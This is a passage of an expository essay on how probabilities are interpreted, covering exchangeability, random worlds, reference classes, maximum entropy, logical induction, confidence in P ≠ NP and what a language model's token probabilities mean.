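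A mistaken judgement of exchangeability is harder to correct with data, because that judgement determines what one can learn from them. If the 10 trials were a beginner's first archery shots and the two misses came first, the order suggests that the archer is improving, and 9/12 is probably too low.

The theorem also requires a series that could continue without end. Suppose you draw both balls from an urn containing one red ball and one black one. The two possible orders are equally probable, so your opinions are exchangeable. You are also certain that the colours will differ. No mixture of fixed chances reproduces these opinions, because every mixture gives a probability of at least 1/2 that two draws match.

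### Counting the worlds that fit what you know

De Finetti's theorem starts from opinions that somebody already has. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, tried to calculate the opinions from a knowledge base, which is a list of everything a reasoner knows. The list can mix statistics with general laws and facts about individuals. Their random-worlds method treats every possible world as equally likely, so the degree of confidence in a claim φ, given a knowledge base KB, is

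(number of worlds in which KB and φ are both true) / (number of worlds in which KB is true).

This is the same kind of ratio as in Van Horn's counting theorem, but each world here is one way of assigning names, properties and relations to N individuals. Since N is usually large but unknown, the method takes the limit of the ratio as N grows. It treats statistics in the knowledge base as approximate, because "exactly 80% of these patients have hepatitis" would imply that the number of patients is a multiple of five.

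Suppose a doctor knows that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. The method gives a confidence of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis, for the following reason:

1. Sort the worlds that fit the knowledge base into groups, so that the worlds in a group differ only in which individual is called Eric.
2. Within a group, the name can belong to any of the patients with jaundice, and there is one world for each of them.
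3. About 80% of those patients have hepatitis, so Eric has it in about 80% of the group's worlds.
4. This is true of every group, so it is true of all the worlds together.

The method in effect treats Eric as a randomly chosen patient with jaundice, because nothing in the knowledge base distinguishes him from the others. It also handles added information sensibly. If 90% of birds fly and we know only that Tweety is a bird, the probability that Tweety flies is 0.9. If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that almost no penguins fly, the probability becomes 0. Learning that Tweety is also yellow changes nothing, provided the knowledge base does not connect colour with flight.

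One weakness is that the answers depend on the vocabulary, because subdividing the cases changes the probabilities, as it did in Van Horn's count. An object is white with probability 1/2 if "white" is the only predicate, but with probability 1/3 if we add "red" and "blue" and state that everything is exactly one of the three colours. Bacchus and colleagues suggest that the choice of vocabulary may express some knowledge. They also cite a proof by Halpern and Daphne Koller that essentially no interesting method of going beyond deduction can avoid this dependence.

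Some answers depend less than others on the choice of basic predicates, though. Suppose half of all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and we know nothing about Opus. If the basic predicates are "bird" and "flies", Opus is a bird with probability 1/2. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", that probability is 2/3. Tweety flies with probability 1/2 either way. The knowledge base contains a statistic that supports the figure for Tweety, but nothing that supports any particular figure for Opus.

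A more serious weakness is that samples, at least when described in the obvious way, do not affect the method's probabilities for objects outside them. Suppose 90% of the birds in a sample fly and Tweety is a bird outside the sample. The method still gives a probability of 1/2 that Tweety flies, because it treats the birds inside and outside the sample as unrelated populations. Carnap had already found this fault in equal weights and preferred another weighting. For three objects that may or may not have some property, he gave equal weight to each possible number of objects with the property (none, one, two or three), then divided that weight among the arrangements with that number. If the first object has the property, the probability that the third has it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it does under Laplace's rule.

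Bacchus and colleagues describe their own related variant, which assumes that each property has an unknown propensity and that all propensities are equally likely. This variant learns from samples, but it also learns from unrepresentative groups. Given that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall.

### One person in two groups

Eric's case was easy because the doctor had statistics for one obviously relevant group. Fred belongs to two such groups, because he has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Bacchus and colleagues suppose that 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. If there are no figures for people in both groups, how likely is Fred to get heart disease?

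This is the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases whose frequency we use for a single case, and Fred belongs to many such groups. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with suitable statistics. But neither heavy smokers nor people with high cholesterol are the narrower class, because the two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Under Henry Kyburg's more elaborate rules for choosing a class, we can conclude only that Fred's probability is somewhere between 0 and 1, which is true of any probability.

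A narrower class can also be a worse guide. Eric belongs to the class consisting of himself and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis. This class is narrower than the class of all jaundiced patients, and if it is large, we know that almost nobody in it has hepatitis. Under Reichenbach's rule, the doctor would then have to ignore the 80%, so defenders of such rules have to say which classes are legitimate. The random-worlds method needs no such restriction. The low frequency in this contrived class already holds in almost every world, so adding it to the knowledge base has no effect.

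The random-worlds method can also combine frequencies. If a person is the only member of two groups, or if the groups barely overlap, frequencies of α and β give

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

This is a case of Dempster's rule. If 80% of Quakers and 80% of Republicans were pacifists, the formula would give a rare Quaker Republican a 0.94 probability of being a pacifist. That seems reasonable for two independent pieces of evidence in the same direction. But for Fred, whose two risk factors give 15% and 9% chances of heart disease, the formula gives about 0.017, which is lower than either. This happens because the formula treats 1/2 as neutral and so counts both figures as evidence against heart disease.

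The formula does not strictly apply to Fred, because many heavy smokers have high cholesterol, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions we add. Suppose instead that 5% of all people get heart disease, and that smoking and cholesterol are independent both among those who get it and among those who do not. Fred's two frequencies are then evidence for heart disease, and Bayes' rule gives him a probability of about 0.25 of getting it.

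On a frequency reading, Fred has one probability as a person with high cholesterol and another as a smoker, but none as an individual. Von Mises accepted this consequence. The confidence reading allows a single number for Fred, and the probability rules permit almost any value. But a doctor who wants to base that number on evidence must still decide how to combine the same two frequencies. Using everything known about Fred doesn't solve the problem, because a full enough description fits nobody else, so there are no useful statistics for it.

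### Indifference and maximum entropy

The random-worlds method gives equal probability to all worlds because the reasoner has no grounds for preferring one to another. Keynes, who criticized this reasoning, named it the principle of indifference. Earlier examples showed that it gives different answers when we divide a list of cases differently. The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because they have no finest list of cases to use instead.

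The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. How likely is a cube to have a side of at most 1/2 foot? If we treat all lengths alike, the answer is 1/2. But those same cubes have faces with an area of at most 1/4 square foot. The possible areas range from 0 to 1 square foot, so treating all areas alike gives 1/4. The same cubes also have a volume of at most 1/8 cubic foot, out of volumes between 0 and 1, so treating all volumes alike gives 1/8.

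Jaynes replied that we should assign the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge. For the cubes, this might mean treating length, area and volume the same way. A density proportional to 1/x does this, because switching from length to area or volume only multiplies it by a constant. If the sides are between 1/4 foot and 1 foot long, this density gives a probability of 1/2 that a side is at most 1/2 foot, and calculating with area or volume gives the same result.

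However, the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 is infinite, so the method gives no answer to the original problem, in which cubes can be as small as we like. Someone must also judge which changes of description leave our knowledge the same. For example, a visitor who has seen a worker set each cube's length with a dial may have good reason to treat length differently from volume.

Jaynes also championed a more general rule for problems in which we know something, but not enough to fix the probabilities. The entropy of a distribution is

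−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is larger the more evenly the distribution spreads its probability. The principle of maximum entropy tells us to choose, among all the distributions that fit what we know, the one with the highest entropy. If we know only that a die has six faces, this gives each face 1/6. If we also know that the average throw is 4.5 rather than 3.5, it gives a six about 0.35 and a one about 0.05, with each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face before it.

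*Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, a companion work on the random-worlds method, links this principle to counting worlds. With 100 objects that may or may not be white, about 3,400 times as many worlds have 50 white objects as have 30. As the number of objects grows, almost all the worlds that fit a knowledge base have proportions close to those with the highest entropy. So when a knowledge base mentions only properties of individuals and not relations between them, we can often find the random-worlds answer by maximizing entropy. This is also why the method lets us learn so little from samples, because about half of the unsampled birds fly in almost every world.

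Symmetry arguments can also conflict with how the physical world behaves. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states, and we treat every arrangement as equally likely. If we count the particles as distinct, there are four arrangements, and the probability that they share a state is 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the probability is 2/3. If we also rule out shared states, one arrangement remains, and the probability is 0. The first count fits no known particles, though it may look the most natural. Physicists found that the second is right for photons and the third for electrons, which they could not have learned from the principle of indifference.

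### Probabilities as predictions

All these ways of getting from frequencies to confidence in a single claim require somebody to choose a description, whether a reference class, a vocabulary or a way of measuring cubes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) makes that choice part of what a probability is. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which has two parts. The first turns a situation into an abstraction, such as "a woman with this genetic mutation" or a set of air-pressure readings. The second is a predictor, a function that takes the abstraction and an event and returns a number.

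Even the odds in a casino depend on such a method. We normally describe a roulette wheel as symmetrical and ignore everything else about it. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used more information, and its predictions were more accurate than the usual odds.

Predictions are useful, on this account, if they are calibrated on a finite set of cases, in the sense that the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur:

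p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Unlike the usual test of calibration, this one can pool cases with different probabilities.

Höltgen uses the example of an umbrella to show why this matters for decisions. Suppose you lose 1 unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting wet. You then expect to lose less by carrying the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. Now take 40 days with a forecast of 0.1 and 60 with a forecast of 0.5, and suppose it rains on 4 of the first group and 30 of the second, so that both groups of forecasts are calibrated. If you carry the umbrella only when the forecast is above 0.25, you lose 12 units on the first group and 30 on the second, which is the total of 42 you would expect from the forecasts. You would lose 66 if you always carried it and 102 if you never did.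 The forecasts do not have to describe real chances for this to work, so they would be just as useful if the weather were determined in advance.

Calibration also gives a reason to obey the addition rule. Suppose a calibrated set of predictions includes one for each of two events that cannot both happen. If we replace these with a single prediction that one or the other will happen, the number of predicted events that occur stays the same, so the set stays calibrated only if the new probability is the sum of the old ones.

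A method's good record is some evidence that it will be calibrated on future cases, though nobody can check this in advance. Suppose a method overestimates probabilities by 0.2 on average across a large population of cases. Fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an average overestimate below 0.05. A good record on 500 cases is therefore reassuring if those cases resemble the future ones.

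Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because different methods can be calibrated on different sets, and people can choose the method that suits their purpose. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on figures for women with the same mutation. Höltgen holds that this was her own risk, but that it depended on a model, as every probability does. In Fred's case, 15% may be calibrated for people with high cholesterol and 9% for heavy smokers. This helps an insurer who covers one of those groups, but not a doctor whose patients are all heavy smokers with high cholesterol, because neither figure is necessarily calibrated for them.

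The account combines the Bayesian view that people construct probabilities, with no true ones to discover, and the frequentist view that a count of actual results determines whether the numbers are good. If all the predictions in a calibrated set are the same number, that number is the relative frequency in the set.

A defender of physical chances could reply that Höltgen's argument applies only to our estimates of chances. The temperature of a room does not depend on the thermometer used to measure it, and a radioactive atom may likewise have a chance of decaying that does not depend on any model. Höltgen takes no position on whether the world is deterministic, and argues that quantum chances would be of little use for everyday predictions because nobody could measure enough to calculate them, even for a coin toss. That is a good reason not to rely on such chances in practice, but it does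 not show that they do not exist. It also leaves open why some methods stay calibrated year after year. A believer in chances can answer that the estimates from these methods are close to the real chances.

A Bayesian could object that trusting a method to stay calibrated is itself a degree of confidence about the future, so the account presupposes such confidence when it was meant to replace it. Höltgen anticipates this objection and replies that a simple machine can measure, predict and act without having beliefs. Someone still has to decide whether to rely on the machine, though, and its track record can inform that decision but not settle it.

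The two sides disagree most about decisions that a person makes only once. A prediction of 0.6 cannot be calibrated by itself, because the event either happens or does not. Höltgen accepts that we cannot hope for calibration on just a few grave decisions, such as the choice of a cancer treatment, and suggests that more caution may be sensible there. Past calibration still gives some reason to expect an event with a high predicted probability. A Bayesian would say that the patient needs a degree of confidence about this one treatment, even if there is never a set of similar decisions to group it with.

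## Confidence in mathematical claims

People can be uncertain about a claim even when they aren't missing any facts about the world. The definition of π determines whether its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is a 7, but nobody has computed that digit, so a confidence of about 1/10 seems right. Researchers use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about a claim that logic or arithmetic has already settled. It differs from uncertainty about whether a cancer treatment will work, which depends on facts about the patient that nobody yet knows.

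*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) compares uncertainty about mathematical claims with ordinary uncertainty by imagining a computer whose program we know but whose output we haven't seen. If the output depends on a coin toss, we have to look at the coin to learn the result. But if the program computes whether a distant digit of π is even, we can work out the answer by thinking, given enough time.

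### Why the rules require certainty

The digits of π are the same in every possible world, so the claim that its 10¹⁰⁰th digit is 7 is true either in all of them or in none. Any probability measure on possible worlds therefore gives the claim probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and cannot give it 1/10.

Assigning probabilities to sentences instead does not help. A long enough calculation would determine the digit, so either "the digit is 7" or its negation follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Suppose "the digit is 7" follows. Then "if these axioms are true, the digit is 7" is a logical truth and must have probability 1, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain that the digit is 7. They must likewise be certain of every other theorem, however long its proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

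The arguments for the rules lead to the same requirement. Suppose the digit is 7 and you sell for 0.10 euros a ticket that pays 1 euro if it is 7. You lose 0.90 euros in every possible world, so this is a Dutch book, although nobody can recognise it without computing the digit. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strong, because to make a Dutch book, a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the customer does not. The accuracy argument is just as strict. A confidence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 has a Brier score of 0.81 in every possible world, while a confidence of 1 would have scored 0.

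Only under the confidence interpretation is it useful to assign mathematical claims probabilities between 0 and 1. A frequentist can report that 95 of the first 1,000 decimal digits of π are 7s, but still gives the claim that a particular digit is 7 a probability of either 0 or 1. Someone who has to bet on that digit needs a probability they can work out today. Some philosophers accept logical omniscience as an ideal that real people fall short of, but the bettor can't use an ideal reasoner's confidence without being able to find out what it is.

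### Rules for a reasoner with limited time

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a logical truth must have probability 1 only if the reasoner knows that it is one. In effect, this replaces the possible worlds with whatever cases the reasoner has not ruled out. Some of these cases are impossible, such as the one Lois Lane believes in, where Superman saves the world and Clark Kent does not. For the digit of π there are ten cases, and our confidences in them should add up to 1 because we know that exactly one is true.

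The betting and accuracy arguments can be adapted to this weaker rule. Selling the ticket for 0.10 no longer counts as a sure loss, because you would gain if the digit were 3, and you have not ruled that out. Similarly, no other set of confidences is more accurate in all ten cases than 1/10 for each digit.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber relaxed the assumption of logical omniscience to explain how scientists learn from facts they already know. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and this success counted strongly in the theory's favour. But conditionalizing on a known fact changes nothing, because its probability is already 1. Physicists instead learned that the theory implied the fact. Suppose a physicist was 0.2 confident in the theory, and gave probability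 0.9 to its accounting for the orbit if it was true and 0.1 if it was false. Discovering that it does account for the orbit should raise the physicist's confidence to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. A logically omniscient physicist would already have known what the theory implied, and so could not have learned anything this way.

In *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, Gaifman (2004) assigns probabilities to claims of pure arithmetic relative to the deductions that a reasoner can make, and stresses that these probabilities shift with context. On a view like this, someone with only a pencil can reasonably give 1/10 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. This is less reasonable for someone with a laptop, who could compute the digit almost at once. Keynes made probability relative to evidence, and this view also makes it relative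 to what a reasoner can work out from that evidence.

These proposals permit uncertainty about the digit but give little guidance on how to assign probabilities. Under Hacking's rule, you could give 0.99 to 7 and divide the remaining 0.01 among the other nine digits. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rules until someone finds a proof doesn't settle which probabilities to use before then.

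### A market in sentences

Their own answer, logical induction, weakens the Dutch book standard without giving it up. Instead of ruling out every sure loss, it rules out losses that a reasonably fast computer program could inflict again and again. It works as follows:

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language. The price is the reasoner's confidence in the sentence, and a ticket on the sentence is worth 1 euro if it is true.
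2. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
3. Traders study the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. Each trader is a program whose running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³ steps.
4. We value each trader's holdings in every world that fits the theorems published so far. These worlds have to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but they may contain errors of arithmetic that nobody has yet exposed.
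5. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 0.50 euros, and the deductive process publishes a proof on day 20. A trader who buys one ticket a day risks at most 9.50 euros before the proof appears. After that, every ticket is worth 1 euro, so the trader is 500 euros ahead by day 1,000 and keeps gaining. These prices therefore do not form a logical inductor. By contrast, a trader who knows one distant digit of π can gain 0.90 euros on a ticket, but cannot make unlimited profit from that fact if the price rises to 1 euro once the digit is proved.

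A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B is provable. Ten tickets on A at 0.20 each and ten on B at 0.30 each cost 5 euros, and once the theorem is proved, they are worth at least 10 euros in every remaining world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why it matters that we value tickets by worlds. If tickets paid only when someone proved the sentence, their prices would estimate provability rather than truth. A sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted would then deserve a price of 0, and so would its negation. If we instead value the tickets in worlds where exactly one of the two is true, their prices can add up to 1.

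Traders' orders must also change continuously with the price, because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, "the price of this sentence is below 0.50" is true at any lower price, so traders should buy it, and false at 0.50 or more, so they should sell it. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50, they would trade at every price. Continuity ensures that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which the trader sells, there is a price at which the trader does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to build an algorithm that produces a logical inductor. Every day, the algorithm combines more traders into one "supertrader" and looks for prices that the supertrader cannot exploit.

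### What a logical inductor learns, and when

Every price in a logical inductor converges to a limit. If a price kept moving from below 0.40 to above 0.50 and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 0.10 each time. The limits are coherent, which means they follow the ordinary rules of probability, including omniscience about theorems. Every theorem has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add. The limits correspond to a probability measure on the worlds consistent with the axioms.

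Learning to trust a claim before it is proved is more difficult. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program would prove the claim "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2", but this might take far more than n days. Because a simple rule generates all these claims, the price of the nth claim on day n must approach 1. If it kept falling below 0.99, a trader could buy the claim each time, wait for the proof and collect the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

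A similar theorem applies to a sequence of claims that ever more distant digits of π are 7s. If no efficient strategy can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be 7s, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 1/10. If the price stayed at 0.12, a trader could sell a ticket on each claim and gain 0.02 per ticket on average.

Even a good reasoner's record can look poorly calibrated, though. Suppose statements arrive in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every statement in a block makes the same claim, that a certain distant digit of π is even, with a different digit for each block. A confidence of 1/2 is right for each statement. But each block is at least nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so at the end of any block, either at least 90% of the statements so far are true or at most 10% are. Garrabrant and colleagues prove calibration for sequences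 in which the frequency of true statements converges. For sequences like this one, they can guarantee only that the record will look calibrated from time to time.

These results all concern what happens eventually. The theorems give no useful limit on how long a logical inductor takes to notice a pattern, and they do not guarantee coherence on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so it could price both "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is 7" and "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is 3" at 0.99 for the first million days. No one can determine from the criterion alone how confident to be today. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

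It is also limited in what it can learn about general laws. In the example of the slow program, the probability it assigns to each individual claim goes to 1, but the probability it assigns to "the output is always 0, 1 or 2" settles below 1, because no proof of that claim exists. This violates Gaifman's condition for "every". Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can approach opinions that meet Gaifman's condition, are coherent even in a weak sense, and avoid certainty about claims that nobody can prove or refute.

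Logical induction is a standard for reasoning over unlimited time, but it shows that a confidence of 1/10 in a settled claim can belong to a consistent theory, which the ordinary rules of probability seemed to exclude. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) develops another model of fair bets on unproved statements and connects it with Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish a theorem only with high probability. MacFie warns that such proofs would be inherently subjective.

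### Frequencies among similar problems

A frequentist can explain the 1/10 more simply, as the share of 7s among the digits of π. Eight of the first 100 decimal digits are 7s, as are 95 of the first 1,000. On this account, a person who is 0.1 confident that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7 is describing the whole class of digits, and the puzzle about worlds disappears because the digits do differ from one another. The theorem about π gives this account some support, since the prices in a logical inductor approach the frequency among similar claims.

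The account works for π because the class is obvious and nobody knows of any relevant difference between distant digits. A famous conjecture is a harder test. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is quick to check, but no known method finds one much faster than trying every group. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method exists. P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026.

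Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, has put numbers on his confidence that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted a related hypothesis. He then raised it to 96% after they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computing with additions and multiplications.

If the 96% is a frequency, what is it a frequency of? One candidate is the class of prominent conjectures that AI systems helped to settle in the autumn of 2026:

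| Conjecture | Result |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | true |
| VP ≠ VNP | true |
| Unique Games Conjecture | true |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | true |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | false |
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 | false |

Bernhard Riemann called his hypothesis "very probable" in 1859, in a passage that opens Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) discusses the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture rules out one kind of advantage for quantum computers, and Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) treats its proof as a successful prediction. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how fast the work of multiplying two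 large tables of numbers grows with their size. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports that colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" that it was 2, but that the correct value is 9/4.

Four of the six conjectures are true, which suggests a confidence of about 0.67. But P ≠ NP is a claim that some computations are hard, and of the four conjectures in the table that restrict what computers can do quickly, three are true, which suggests 0.75. A still narrower class contains hypotheses about the difficulty of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and a stronger version of it belong to this class, and both are false, so the frequency is 0. None of these figures is close to 96%, and we can't tell from the frequencies which class to use. The doctor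 had the same difficulty with Fred, but these classes are also tiny and contain only results famous enough to attract attention.

### Confidence in P ≠ NP

Counting cases also ignores the logical connections between conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that the time needed to solve a standard form of satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, because exponential growth eventually exceeds any polynomial. A coherent person who knows this cannot be more confident in the hypothesis than in P ≠ NP.

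This implication also restricts how opinions should change. Suppose someone has confidence 0.97 in P ≠ NP and e in the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If they learn only that the hypothesis is false, their confidence in P ≠ NP should become

(0.97 − e) / (1 − e).

This equals 0.95 only if e was 0.4. Someone whose confidence in the hypothesis had been 0.9 should have lowered it to 0.7.

Aaronson's smaller revision could still be coherent, because he learned more than that the hypothesis was false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the new algorithm, which takes time 2 raised to a power of roughly n log log n/√log n for n variables. This is only slightly better than exponential and nowhere near polynomial. Someone who had been 0.9 confident in the hypothesis could end up 0.95 confident that P ≠ NP if they thought such a modest algorithm was about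 eight times as likely to be found when P ≠ NP and the hypothesis is false as when P = NP. As in the Monty Hall problem, the answer depends on how the evidence arose. But nobody can estimate that factor of eight by counting, because there are no other cases in which P = NP to compare.

A frequentist could instead check the track record of the person who states the probabilities. If Aaronson gave 96% to many mathematical claims, about 96% of them should turn out to be true. Such a record would be a reason to trust his judgement, and nobody would have to decide which conjectures resemble P ≠ NP. But the record would describe his predictions as a whole, so anyone who used it to judge P ≠ NP would have to assume that this prediction is at least as reliable as the others.

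Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about when a proof will appear. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he feels "in my bones" that a proof is not far off, whereas Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". Frequencies may be more useful for predicting when a proof will appear, since that is a future event, than for judging whether P ≠ NP, which arithmetic already determines.

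Aaronson was impressed that AI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is greater than 2, because he had not expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Fortnow argues that a proof that P ≠ NP must show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and that nobody has a good approach to doing so. A reader replied that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did it. The reader added that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months.

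The reader's objection shows that an infinite number of cases does not make a proof impossible, but it does not show that we are close to having the methods for this one. Fortnow's past forecasts also give some reason for caution. In 2022, he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs and checking them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He says he has given up predicting what it will prove next, though he still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI will not find on its own.

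A proof of P ≠ NP tomorrow would refute Fortnow's forecast, but it would barely test Aaronson's latest revision, from 95% to 96%. The Brier score would be 0.0025 for his earlier figure and 0.0016 for the new one.

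## What a language model's probabilities are about

When Aaronson gives P ≠ NP a probability of 96%, the number describes his confidence in a claim. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead assign probabilities to text. Given some text, a model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a special marker that ends the answer.

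### A measure on strings

The outcomes here are strings of tokens. By the product rule, the probability of a string is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

P(t₁t₂…tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂|t₁) × … × P(tₙ|t₁…tₙ₋₁).

Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is. Treat each word as one token. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.35 of being "Sydney", 0.30 of being "Canberra", 0.20 of being "It's" and 0.15 of being "The". After "It's", the next token is "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and "Sydney" with probability 0.1. "The" always leads to "capital is", and then to "Canberra" with probability 0.8 or "Sydney" with probability 0.2. If every answer ends with the name of the city, there are six possible strings:

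| Wording | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| The city alone | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| "It's …" | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| "The capital is …" | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The most probable string is "Sydney", although Canberra has a higher total probability as the answer, because its probability is split more evenly among three wordings. A long string can also have a low probability, however good an answer it is. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of fifty words that each have probability 0.8, which together have a probability of about 0.000014.

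Events are sets of strings, such as all the answers that begin with "It's", which together have probability 0.20. Since answers can be of any length, there are infinitely many possible strings, and their probabilities need not add up to 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes how some probability can "leak" to strings that never end. For example, suppose a model stops after its first token with probability 1/4, after its second (if it gets that far) with probability 1/9, then 1/16 and so on. It then has probability 1/2 of never stopping. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states that a model stops with probability 1 if its successive probabilities of stopping add up to infinity. Du and colleagues proved that many popular kinds of language model do not leak.

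### Grouping strings by meaning

Adding up each column of the table turns a measure on strings into a measure on answers. The grouping of strings by answer is a random variable in Kolmogorov's sense, except that it assigns each string an answer instead of a number.

In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar used this idea to define semantic entropy, and in 2024 Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a way to detect made-up answers. They sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. For the capital of Australia, the entropy of the six strings is 1.48 (using natural logarithms), but the semantic entropy is 0.67. If a model always answered "Canberra" but varied the wording, its semantic entropy would be 0.

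The 0.60 for Canberra still describes what the model will output. If we ask the question 1,000 times, about 600 of the answers will mean Canberra. Anyone can check this frequency without knowing the capital of Australia.

### From generated answers to true ones

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, separate two functions that researchers often treat as one. The first, g, is the probability that a sampled answer has a given meaning. The second, c, is the confidence that an answer with that meaning is correct. The outcomes for g are the texts the model might generate, while the outcomes for c are possible worlds, such as one where Canberra is the capital and one where Sydney is. Matta and colleagues use c as a standard for checking whether the numbers we get from a model could be the confidences of a coherent reasoner, without assuming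 that the model has such a function.

To use sampled answers as evidence about c, they must assume that g and c are equal for every question at the temperature used for the test. They call this assumption sampling faithfulness. Temperature is a setting that controls how varied the model's output is.

The assumption is not obviously true, even of people. A quiz contestant who is 60% confident in Canberra and 40% confident in Sydney should answer "Canberra" every time, so g is 1 and c is 0.6. g can also be lower than c. If we ask for a prime number below 10, a model might output 7 in half of its answers and 2, 3 or 5 in the others. All of these are correct, so the variety doesn't indicate doubt.

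Temperature causes a further problem. The model first gives each possible token a score x, and a temperature T turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σ exp(xᵢ/T).

The probabilities in the Canberra example are for T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them, which reduces the total for Canberra from 0.60 to about 0.55. As T approaches 0, the system always picks the most probable token, so the answer is always "Sydney". Changing T does not change the model, so these figures cannot all be its confidence in Canberra.

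Keeling and Street suggest that T = 1 is the least arbitrary choice, because training typically uses that temperature. They would also sample from all the tokens, whereas many systems discard the less probable ones. But they add that even if we avoid distortion, we still need a reason to expect the share of answers to match the model's confidence.

*On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) uses the term "construct drift" for calculating an uncertainty about one thing and using it to support claims about another. Calling g a confidence is construct drift unless something connects g to c.

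### When training connects them

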